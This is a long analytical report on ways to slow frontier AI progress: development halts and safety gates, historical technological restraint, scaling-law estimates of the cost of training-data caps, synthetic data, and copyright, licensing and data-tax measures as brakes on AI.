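Bostrom concludes that people alive today should want a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith, who gives more weight to future generations, thinks a delay of a few years is probably worth it and a much longer one might be. Both calculations depend on how quickly the risk falls during the delay. A halt in which nobody learned anything about safety would only do harm, even if the initial risk were very high.

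A real halt would have other drawbacks. Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power, because a body strong enough to stop AI development in both the United States and China could abuse that strength. He also thinks people who work on AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the concern that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. These objections apply most strongly to a strictly enforced global halt, and less to a domestic regulator, which can approve or refuse AI projects without running any of its own.

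### What earlier cases of restraint show

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned promising technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he reports that states gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". Maas says elsewhere that his list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis.

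The list is good evidence that people don't build every useful technology they can, but weaker evidence that fear of a technology can stop it. Governments dropped many of these projects because they cost too much, seemed unlikely to work, or lost out in bureaucratic fights. Maas finds only a few cases where concerns about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive. He adds that we probably underestimate how common restraint is, because people forget the weapons that states didn't build.

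Vaccine challenge trials are a case where restraint held. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can show much sooner whether the vaccine works. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that avoiding such trials for COVID-19 lost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in value and between 100,000 and a million lives. It dates the restraint to 1974, when an American law created the review boards that must approve research on people. AI Impacts blames the boards' incentives, because a board may be held responsible if a volunteer dies, but not for the people who die while a vaccine goes through slower trials.

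This restraint may well have been a mistake, but it counts against the determinists' view, because the reward was enormous and would have come within months. It seems to have mattered that the review boards existed before anyone sought their approval, and that their members gained nothing by granting it. Frontier AI has no equivalent board with the power to refuse a training run, although legislators could create one. AI companies would fight it harder than vaccine makers fought the review boards, because an AI company keeps much more of the gain from going faster. Getting advanced AI early could also give a country military power over its neighbours, which getting a vaccine early does not.

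The United States tried and failed in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. Barnett and colleagues describe how the government classified encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a back door. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

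Encryption was hard to restrict because anyone could copy the software and run it on an ordinary computer, and because one country was trying to control something that people everywhere wanted. Published AI models and training methods are similar, and a government that tried to recall them would probably fail for the same reasons. Frontier training is different for now because it takes so many chips. But if the compute needed to reach the same capability keeps halving every eight months, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 100 in under seven years. So a limit on training models as capable as today's best would at first be helped by a physical bottleneck that encryption never had, but that bottleneck would gradually disappear.

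Maas also lists features that helped states give up technologies on their own: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He judged in 2022 that AI had these features weakly or not at all. Profitable products are probably the biggest difference, since revenue from each generation of models helps pay for the next. Public aversion could still grow. The AI 2040 scenario has AI dominating the 2028 American presidential election, though its authors say they aren't confident of that.

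### What this means for a gate

Even if the argument is right that no government can halt AI progress, a gate might still work because it is less restrictive. A company under a halt can only wait, break the rule or lobby for its repeal, but a company facing a gate can also do the safety work and proceed. Carlsmith compares this with aviation, where a regulator certifies aircraft without building any and manufacturers continue to compete.

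Between rival countries, a gate that allows each step in AI development only after it is judged safe can be harder to run than a complete halt. Judging safety may require looking at the developer's most valuable secrets. The United States would be reluctant to show these to an international body with Chinese staff, especially if it suspected China of running a secret project that could use them. Under a halt, inspectors have to find out whether training is happening, but they don't have to judge whether a particular method is safe.

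The premise about rivals also counts against a gate that one company or country adopts alone. If a company has a six-month lead and its gate delays each new model by three months, its rivals catch up after two models, assuming they have no gate and otherwise move at the same speed. A national law would solve this problem among American companies, but they would still face competition from China.

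## What happens to a model when training data runs short

A gate delays a training run, while a data limit lets it proceed with less data. For pretraining, a fitted formula estimates what it would cost a developer to make up for the missing text.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) examines how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The researchers trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Developers at the time mostly built larger models and trained each on about 300 billion tokens. To test their finding, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same amount of compute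 but four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text, on a wide range of tasks.

### The Chinchilla law

The formula, usually called the Chinchilla law, predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the preceding words don't fully determine the next one. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on too little text. The exponents set how quickly each term shrinks. If b is 0.28, doubling the text cuts the data term by about 18%.

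The two exponents are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that, in this case, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows. For Chinchilla, the ratio was 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

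L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If the developer loses half of the text, the data term rises from 0.163 to 0.198, which raises the loss by 0.035. That is a substantial setback, because the same formula puts Gopher's loss only 0.057 above Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla improved on Gopher by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

To get back to a loss of 1.94, the developer must shrink the parameter term by the same 0.035, from 0.083 to 0.049. This takes 4.9 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training the larger model on half the text takes about 2.5 times the compute.

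With a quarter of the text, the data term rises by 0.077, which leaves only 0.006 for the parameter term. To compensate, the model would need about 2,190 times as many parameters and 550 times the compute. With an eighth of the text, the data term rises by 0.129, more than the whole parameter term, so even an infinitely large model could not make up the difference.

These figures are extremely sensitive to how the formula is fitted. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted it to 240 of the original data points, recovered from a published chart. It found that the original paper had rounded its constants, most seriously b, which was 0.2849 before rounding, and that the fitting software had stopped too early. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They fit the recovered points better and imply about 20 tokens per parameter,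 the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used, while the original constants imply about 70.

| Text that remains | Original fit, rounded | Original fit, unrounded | Re-estimated fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 4.9x parameters, 2.5x compute | 3.8x parameters, 1.9x compute | 2.4x parameters, 1.2x compute |
| A quarter | 2,190x parameters, 550x compute | 130x parameters, 33x compute | 15x parameters, 3.7x compute |
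| An eighth | No model is large enough | No model is large enough | No model is large enough |

The 550x figure is mostly an artefact of rounding. On the better fit, a developer that lost three-quarters of its text would need 3.7 times the compute to reach the same loss, or about one year's growth in training compute. With an eighth of the text, an infinitely large model would still miss the original loss, but by only 0.004. The fit isn't precise enough to tell whether a gap that small is real.

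Many developers also have more slack than Chinchilla did. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, describe training on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter. On the re-estimated fit, a developer with an eighth of that text could reach the same loss with a model 5.7 times as large, and would spend about 30% *less* compute on training. The penalty would come later, since each token the model produced would take 5.7 times the computation. (The original rounded fit is much gloomier and puts the training compute at 17 times as much.)

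### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model is trained on each token once. A developer who is short of text can train on the same text in several passes, called epochs.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) extended the scaling law so that a token is worth less each time it is repeated, and fitted it to a large set of controlled runs. They found that repeating data helped, with diminishing returns, despite earlier advice to avoid it. Adding computer code to the text let them scale a further 2x. Text in other languages can also partly make up for a shortage in one, according to work reviewed in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

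Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual methods, more passes over the text helped at first and then made the model worse, because it began to memorise the text, a problem called overfitting. Making the model larger didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The harm from extra passes contradicts the form of the 2023 law, in which another pass never makes a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues had noticed the problem and left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the law.

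Kim and colleagues fixed this problem by increasing weight decay, a standard setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, and 8 to 16 passes through the text, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

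They then trained several models of 300 million parameters separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three such models together beat 3.43, and the limit for an infinite number was 3.34, or 3.27 with better settings. They estimated that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match what they could reach by increasing both the size and the number of models. A user doesn't have to run the whole ensemble to get most of the benefit, since a single small model that learned from eight others kept 83% of the gain.

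A more practical test used mathematical text to train an existing model further. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion.

In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency on the group's own benchmark after a few weeks' work. The group says an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, totaling 18 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on a billion.

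Both results come from tiny datasets. Kim and colleagues mainly used 200 million tokens, 1/7,000 of Chinchilla's dataset, and they rely on extrapolation for their belief that the gains will last at larger scales. The methods also use a lot of compute. Training Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight passes takes about 1,100 times the compute of training a model with Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens for one pass over the same text. The qlabs.sh ensemble has 180 parameters for every token, and at that ratio an ensemble trained on Chinchilla's dataset would need 252 trillion parameters.

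Still, such ordinary techniques gave gains of five or ten times surprisingly quickly. Researchers had probably not looked very hard for them, because they had plenty of text and were limited by compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the similar possibility that developers found methods that work best at large scale because they were already scaling up compute. If the law made text scarce, research would likewise shift towards methods that get more out of each token.

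### Text written by models

Developers can also generate text. Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is probably the largest published comparison of synthetic text with ordinary web text. Researchers trained more than 1,000 models for it, using over 100,000 hours of chip time. They tested two kinds of synthetic text, web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook-style material that a model had written.

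Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text. Textbook-style text alone gave notably higher loss on many subjects, especially when there was little of it. But when the total dataset was large, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text.

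A cap on human text might still limit training, but synthetic text could weaken it. Synthetic text added to the supply of human text without replacing it, because the best mixture was still two-thirds human and rephrasing needs a human original. But the generator has itself learned from a large body of human text, and some of what it learned gets into its output. A company could therefore obey a strict cap on human text while training on the output of a model that predates the cap. If a fairly small generator is good enough, many companies could do this.

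Relying on generated text can cause model collapse, in which models get steadily worse as each one trains on the previous one's output. For example, a collection of a million sentences might contain 1,000 obscure facts that appear once each. Suppose a model learns the collection perfectly, so that it states each of these facts about once in every million sentences. If it then writes a million sentences, about 37% of the obscure facts will be missing by chance, while others will appear two or three times.

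A second model trains only on the new sentences, so it cannot reproduce the facts missing from them. When it writes the next million sentences, more facts are lost. By the fifth generated collection, about 73% are gone. Common facts survive, so each model covers a narrower range of facts than the one before. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors learn as though they were true. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data.

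If developers add each batch of generated sentences to the human ones instead of replacing them, every later model still sees all 1,000 facts. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models didn't collapse when real and synthetic data accumulated this way. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that too much synthetic data can make a model worse than one trained only on real data, which fits Meta's finding that about 30% synthetic data works best.

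A rule that only stopped developers from gathering new human text would not cause model collapse, because they could still train each new model on the human text they already had. They would lack new material about recent events. A rule that made them delete their existing text would be much more dangerous to them.

### How much human text is left

Developers may run short of text even if no new law restricts it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. They projected that if trends continued, developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

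Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, had expected in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024, then moved the date to 2028 in an update. In a later forecast, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI said developers could plausibly exhaust general public text before 2027. It did not expect this to stop large training runs, because synthetic data and data such as images and video could fill the gap. The newest research on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, which runs to November 2026, does not revise the estimate of the stock of text.

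In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, Trask and Strahm argue that data is plentiful but AI developers can't get access to most of it. The largest training set they found, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 30 trillion tokens, or about 180 terabytes. The world has digitised some 180 to 200 zettabytes, about a billion times as much. They say hospitals, banks and companies hold most of this data and won't share it, because owners lose control of their data once someone else has a copy. They propose a government programme to develop systems that would let owners decide which of a model's outputs may draw on their data.

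Comparing the data in bytes exaggerates how much of it could help a language model, because the total includes financial transactions and industrial sensor readings as well as writing, and presumably many duplicates. But even if only a millionth of the total were useful, that would be 180,000 terabytes, or 1,000 times the largest training set on their list. A data limit that covered only public text would make private records more valuable to developers and let the owners charge more for them.

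### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

The discussion so far has treated all tokens as equally useful, but models learn far more from some text than from other text, and developers have become much better at selecting it. If better data selection explains most of the improvement usually credited to algorithms, restricting data could slow capability growth more than the Chinchilla law suggests.

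*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that a few innovations mattered, chiefly reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but that better data has contributed far more than most of the others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests more tentatively that most of the fall in the compute needed for a given capability might come from data quality. It warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

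*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site in September 2026, directly compares how much datasets and model recipes contributed to progress from 2019 to 2025. Researchers chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year, trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was worth a 3.7-fold increase. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

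The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, so together they should multiply to about 44x. But when the researchers changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over the six years. The gains may overlap more than it seems, or the measurements may be noisy. Some of the multipliers rely on extrapolation, and the researchers ran each combination in the full grid only once.

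Scale is a greater problem, since the largest runs were a hundred million times smaller than one of 10^27 FLOP. The researchers suspect that careful selection matters less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large runs possible, a benefit that small runs cannot show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some support to the second point. It finds that efficiency improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers who kept scaling up their compute, and by far less for those who stayed small. The experiment therefore probably overstates the role of data at the frontier, by an unknown amount.

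Even if most of the improvement came from data, it matters how the data improved. Most of the newer datasets in the experiment were selected from the same large web crawl using better filters. A cap on the number of tokens per model would still let developers improve their filters, and would give them more reason to. Stricter filtering would eventually stop helping, because it leaves less text and the model has to train on the same text repeatedly. The researchers note that training for dozens of passes on a small, excellent dataset gives worse results than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

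Cutting off web crawling would do more damage, because developers would have less text to filter. The claim that progress comes mostly from data supports this kind of data limit more strongly than any other.

### What a cap on human text would do

Suppose a law freezes the amount of human text that any one model may train on, while training compute keeps growing 4x a year, the rate Kim and colleagues use. A developer would otherwise double both parameters and text every year, but under the law all the extra compute has to go into parameters. The table uses the re-estimated fit, starts from a model like Chinchilla, and assumes for now that the model trains on each token once.

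| Years after the freeze | Compute of an unrestricted developer | Compute needed to match it with frozen text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4x | 4.8x |
| 2 | 16x | 54x |
| 3 | 64x | No amount is enough |

A cap on training data has little effect at first. By the second year it makes further capability gains expensive, and in the third it narrowly prevents them. A developer that started with a small model and a very large dataset would reach these limits later.

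Repetition, ensembles and synthetic text all raise that ceiling. To keep up with an unrestricted rival, a developer with restricted data would have to double what it gets from each token every year. A fivefold gain like the one Kim and colleagues reported would be enough for a little over two years, and a tenfold gain for a little over three, if the methods worked at full scale and the developer could pay for them. After that, it would need new methods. Nobody knows whether researchers could keep doubling data efficiency, and the easy gains usually come first.

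A freeze at 30 trillion tokens would also bring forward a shortage that developers already expect. Epoch estimates the stock of public text at 300 trillion tokens, which developers would reach in a little over three years if they doubled their training data every year. The law would hold them back until then but make much less difference afterwards, unless unrestricted developers had gained access to private data by that point.

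For the first few years, then, a cap on human text seems more likely to make developers use increasing amounts of resources, mostly compute, than to stop pretraining from improving models. It would stop those improvements only if data efficiency stalls and the law also covers synthetic text. Even then, it would not restrict the data that models generate for themselves in reinforcement learning. The companies with the most chips, which tend to be the ones at the frontier, could keep up with the growing need for compute the longest.

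## Legal and commercial control over training data

A cap on human text works only if someone can keep the text away from developers. Authors, publishers and website owners have been trying to do this for several years, mostly because they want to be paid. Their record gives a rough idea of how much data rules could slow capability growth.

### Why data is harder to control than chips

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) argues that governments have neglected data as a way of controlling frontier AI, but also explains why using it this way is difficult. Data is non-rival, which means that any number of developers can train on the same encyclopedia without leaving less for the others. It is also often non-excludable, which means that its owner can't easily stop people from taking it. Chips differ from data in both respects, and in two others.

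| | Training data | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared use | Any number of developers can train on the same text | A chip working on one run is unavailable for another |
| Copying | Costs almost nothing | Requires a factory that very few companies can build |
| Excluding people | Hard once the text is on the public web | A seller can refuse to deliver |
| Hiding | 30 trillion tokens fit on nine 20-terabyte hard drives | A large cluster needs a data centre and a lot of electricity |

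A government can halve a company's computing capacity by taking away half of its chips, but an order to delete half of its training text works only if nobody kept a copy.

Hausenloy and colleagues still see an opportunity, because developers need ever more text and public text is running out. Whoever controls access to new text could slow the growth of models. But Hausenloy and colleagues overstate how fast the need for text grows. They cite Hoffmann and colleagues for the claim that data requirements rise roughly in line with compute. Under the Chinchilla rule from that paper, 100 times the compute calls for only ten times the text.

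They describe about 15 mechanisms for governing data. Most are meant to keep dangerous material out of models, but these four could also support a limit on the amount of data:

- Large developers, and the vendors who sell them data, would report their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor.
- Vendors would verify the identity of anyone buying large amounts of data, as banks do with new customers.
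- Publishers would hide random strings, called canary tokens, in their documents and register them with a regulator. Developers would have to search their training data for these strings and leave out any document containing one.
- Developers would give the regulator evidence that a finished model came from the dataset they declared.

A token cap would be very hard to enforce without the reports. The identity checks would miss any developer that collects its own data instead of dealing with a vendor. Canary tokens work only if developers cooperate, because anyone who knows the string can delete it and keep the rest of the document. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that synthetic data could undermine the whole approach in the long run, since a company can generate it in secret.

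### American copyright law at the end of 2026

Training involves copying, and copyright lets a work's owner control copying. In the United States, a developer that trains without permission therefore relies on fair use, a defence that allows some unauthorised copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it does something new with the work (is "transformative"); the nature of the work; how much of it was used; and the effect on its market. If courts held that training is not fair use, developers would need permission for nearly every recent book, article and photograph in their datasets.

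Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of more than seven million pirated books was not. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025) called the decision a clear blueprint for lawful training, if it survives on appeal. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). At a hypothetical $20 each, seven million books would cost $140 million, which a frontier company can afford.

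Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but more grudgingly. The thirteen authors lost because their evidence was inadequate. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes his warning that AI-written books could flood the market, which could defeat a fair use defense in a better-prepared case.

In September 2026, however, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, and it held that ROSS Intelligence's copying was not fair use. ROSS had trained a legal search engine on material built from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points of law. It wanted to replace Westlaw, and it could have used the judicial opinions themselves, which are free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that the court distinguished generative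 AI in a footnote because ROSS's tool could not write anything original.

The ruling could still weaken chatbot developers' fair use defence, because the court counted lost sales of training licences as harm to Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds this hard to reconcile with the California decisions. Chhabria had called such reasoning circular because a developer owes a licence fee only if its copying is not fair use, so the unpaid fee can't also be the reason the copying is unfair. If other courts follow the Third Circuit's approach, each licence a publisher sells will strengthen the case against developers who did not buy one. Baker Botts suggests that evidence of these sales may matter only where a court has already decided that the use is not transformative.

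No appeals court has decided whether training a generative model is fair use. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a court in New York to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use, and the Justice Department argued in the same case that such training is transformative. The judge had not ruled by early November.

### What the authors' settlement cost Anthropic

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. The potential damages were in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay US$1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in US history, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according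 to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026).

Anthropic's stock market prospectus lets readers compare the settlement with the company's income. The half-year figures below come from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), and the third-quarter revenue comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

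| Anthropic's finances | Amount | The settlement as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | 129% |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 9%, or 17 days' revenue |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 9%, or 8 days' revenue |
| Computing costs, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 17% |

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement exceeded its revenue for the previous half-year when it agreed to pay, but equaled only about a week's revenue a year later. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026) reports that the company had paid only $300 million by the end of 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion in June 2026. Most of the settlement therefore fell due after Anthropic could easily afford it.

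The payment also came too late to slow the development of the models trained on the books. Lee reports that an Anthropic founder began downloading pirated books in early 2021, when the company was preparing to train its first Claude model. The authors sued in 2024. A penalty imposed four or five years after the copying may discourage more piracy, but by then the company has built several generations of models.

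The books were a small part of the available training data. If an average book has 130,000 tokens, the 482,000 books in the settlement contain about 63 billion, or 0.2% of a 30-trillion-token dataset. All seven million pirated books would be about 3%, or less after removing duplicates. Well-edited books may be more useful per token than ordinary web pages, but Anthropic could have bought many of them.

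Anthropic also faces lawsuits from music publishers, Canadian authors, news publishers and Reddit, which is suing over the use of its data. A very large award, or an order to stop using a model, would change this assessment.

### Licences, crawler blocks and European law

Instead of suing, some data owners sell developers a licence to use their material, often with a steady supply of new material. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for its users' posts. Licensing slows a developer only if the price is high or the owner refuses to sell.

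Website owners can also ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. They usually do this with a small text file called robots.txt, which lists the unwanted crawlers and the pages they should not visit. The file doesn't block access, so crawlers can ignore it. Network providers can block crawlers by refusing to send them pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It can do this because its servers sit between a website and its visitors. A crawler can still get through by posing as an ordinary browser.

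*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of C4, a widely used collection of web text, these requests covered. By April 2024, robots.txt files put at least 5% of C4's tokens completely off limits to AI crawlers, including at least 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service, which crawlers usually can't read, restricted about 45% of C4. These figures show how much text owners tried to restrict, which is probably more than developers gave up. They also predate Cloudflare's default block, so the shares have probably risen since.

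If every developer obeyed the terms of service, each would lose about half of its text. On the two more careful fits of the Chinchilla law, making up for that loss would take 1.2 to 1.9 times the compute, or seven weeks to six months of compute growth at 4x a year. It would take more if the lost half contained the best writing, which may be the case given the 28% figure.

European law gives opt-outs some legal force. Under a 2019 directive, companies may copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. Owners must still reserve the right themselves, and the summary is much less detailed than the dataset reports that Hausenloy and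 colleagues want.

Privacy law lets Europeans ask a company what data it holds on them and, in some cases, demand that it delete the data. But deleting a record from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and training a new frontier model for each request would be far too expensive. Regulators can do more than individuals. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts at the request of Ireland's privacy regulator, then went ahead in May 2025.

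That pause delayed the use of a dataset by 11 months, but Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 in the meantime. Anthropic has disclosed a delay to the training of a powerful new model, which it attributes to security concerns, not data. Companies have little reason to announce that their lawyers held up a model, so copyright or privacy claims may have caused unreported delays. If so, the delays were too small to show up in the overall pace of progress.

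### Data rules designed as a brake

Some people want to use data law to slow AI. The simplest idea is to pay for artists' and writers' lawsuits, as the investor Peter Thiel secretly did for the lawsuit that bankrupted the website Gawker. The campaigners hope for a precedent that makes developers license everything they train on. Owners could then refuse, and finding the owners of billions of web pages would be close to impossible. This would severely limit new text, but the campaigners would need to win on fair use, and so far most rulings on generative models have gone against their position.

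A compulsory licence is easier to run but weaker. The law sets a fee, and anyone who pays it may use the work without asking. American musicians record cover versions of released songs this way. Because the owner can't refuse, only the fee slows developers. The table assumes 30 trillion tokens of text and 130,000 tokens per book.

| Fee for a book's worth of text | Cost of the full dataset |
| --- | --- |
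| $1 | $230 million |
| $39 | $9 billion |
| $3,000 | $690 billion |

At $1, the licence would be a negligible expense for a frontier company. At $39, it would cost about as much as all of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. At the settlement's rate of $3,000, almost no one could afford to train at this scale, but that sum compensated authors for piracy, and few web pages are worth as much per word as a published book. A legislature that wanted to pay creators would probably choose a rate near the bottom of the range. Developers might even welcome a modest fixed fee, because it would remove the risk of enormous damages.

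Under a data tax, developers would pay the government. In one version, the tax on a model is its number of parameters times the bytes of data used to train it, times a fixed rate, minus an allowance that exempts small models. A developer that further trains an existing model pays the difference between the new tax and the old one, so it can't avoid the tax by splitting training into many small steps.

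If the government set the tax so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text owed $1 billion, ignoring the allowance, the rate would be about 1.27 × 10^-16 dollars per parameter per byte. A medical model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents. A hypothetical frontier model with 2 trillion parameters and 180 terabytes of text would owe about $46 billion, five times what Anthropic spent on computing in half a year.

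This tax could slow capability growth, but it would mostly be a tax on compute, because its formula multiplies parameters by data. A direct tax on compute would be simpler, since compute is easier to audit. It would also cover repeated training on the same text, which the data tax misses because it counts only the size of the dataset. Either tax would have trouble covering an ensemble of small models that each fall within the allowance.

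A tax also treats all large models alike, although a company that trains the best model yet advances the frontier far more than one that later matches it. The government could tax only models above, say, 30% of the size of the largest one so far. But so few companies are at the frontier that the government might as well require each of them to get permission. The richest companies can pay a tax and train anyway, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand.

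### How developers could avoid or absorb the rules

Developers already have copies of much of the public web. A rule restricting scraping or crawling would not affect those copies and would mostly deprive developers of new writing. To cover the existing copies, the law would have to apply whenever a company trains on protected text, regardless of when it obtained the text. Such a law would regulate each training run, and inspectors would have to determine what data was used.

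Companies could also train in a country with looser copyright law. Japan, for example, has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019. A government can partly prevent this by attaching its rule to sales, as the EU does. A developer that offers a model in the EU must have a copyright policy no matter where it trained the model. The EU has less leverage over a company that doesn't need European customers, or over a government that trains models for its own use.

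Data rules tend to hurt small companies most. ROSS announced that it was closing in 2020, the year Thomson Reuters sued it, and blamed the cost of the case. Anthropic lost the piracy part of its case and grew more than tenfold the following year. A general licensing requirement would put small companies at a greater disadvantage, since large companies can sign deals with every major publisher, and Google and Meta also own platforms where billions of people post. The firms behind the leaders would slow down the most, so the requirement would do little to slow the frontier. With fewer competitors, the leaders might agree more easily to slow down, but they would also have more power over everyone else.

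Expensive text gives developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs much less of it. Some people who worry about AI risk consider this a change for the worse, because they think a system that predicts text is safer than one trained to pursue goals. Developers already use reinforcement learning heavily, so a data rule would probably speed up an existing shift. The rule would barely affect applications with their own data, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

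### Paying creators and slowing capability

Campaigners for creators and campaigners for slower AI can support the same lawsuit, but they want different outcomes. Writers who want payment hope developers will buy many licences, while people who want slower progress hope developers can't get the text at any price. A cheap compulsory licence could satisfy the writers without slowing capability growth. A strict token cap would slow growth but leave writers unpaid for the books it excludes, since developers have no reason to pay for text they aren't allowed to use.

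Copyright law is also a poor way to decide how fast AI should advance. The four fair use factors cover what happens to the work and its market, not whether the resulting model is dangerous. A judge who restricted training on these grounds would restrict a harmless model that competes with novelists more than a dangerous one trained on scientific papers with permission. Some critics also think it is dishonest to use artists' rights as a pretext for seeking a ban on powerful models.

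An alliance with creators to slow AI might not last, because copyright owners can drop a case if they get a good enough offer. In the Anthropic settlement, authors and publishers claimed their share of the money for about 91% of the books.

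## Removing selected data to withhold particular abilities

A developer can remove text on one subject, such as how to make a virus more contagious, and train on everything else. The aim is to withhold one ability while leaving general capability unchanged. Copyright claims and token caps, by contrast, restrict text regardless of what a model could learn from it.

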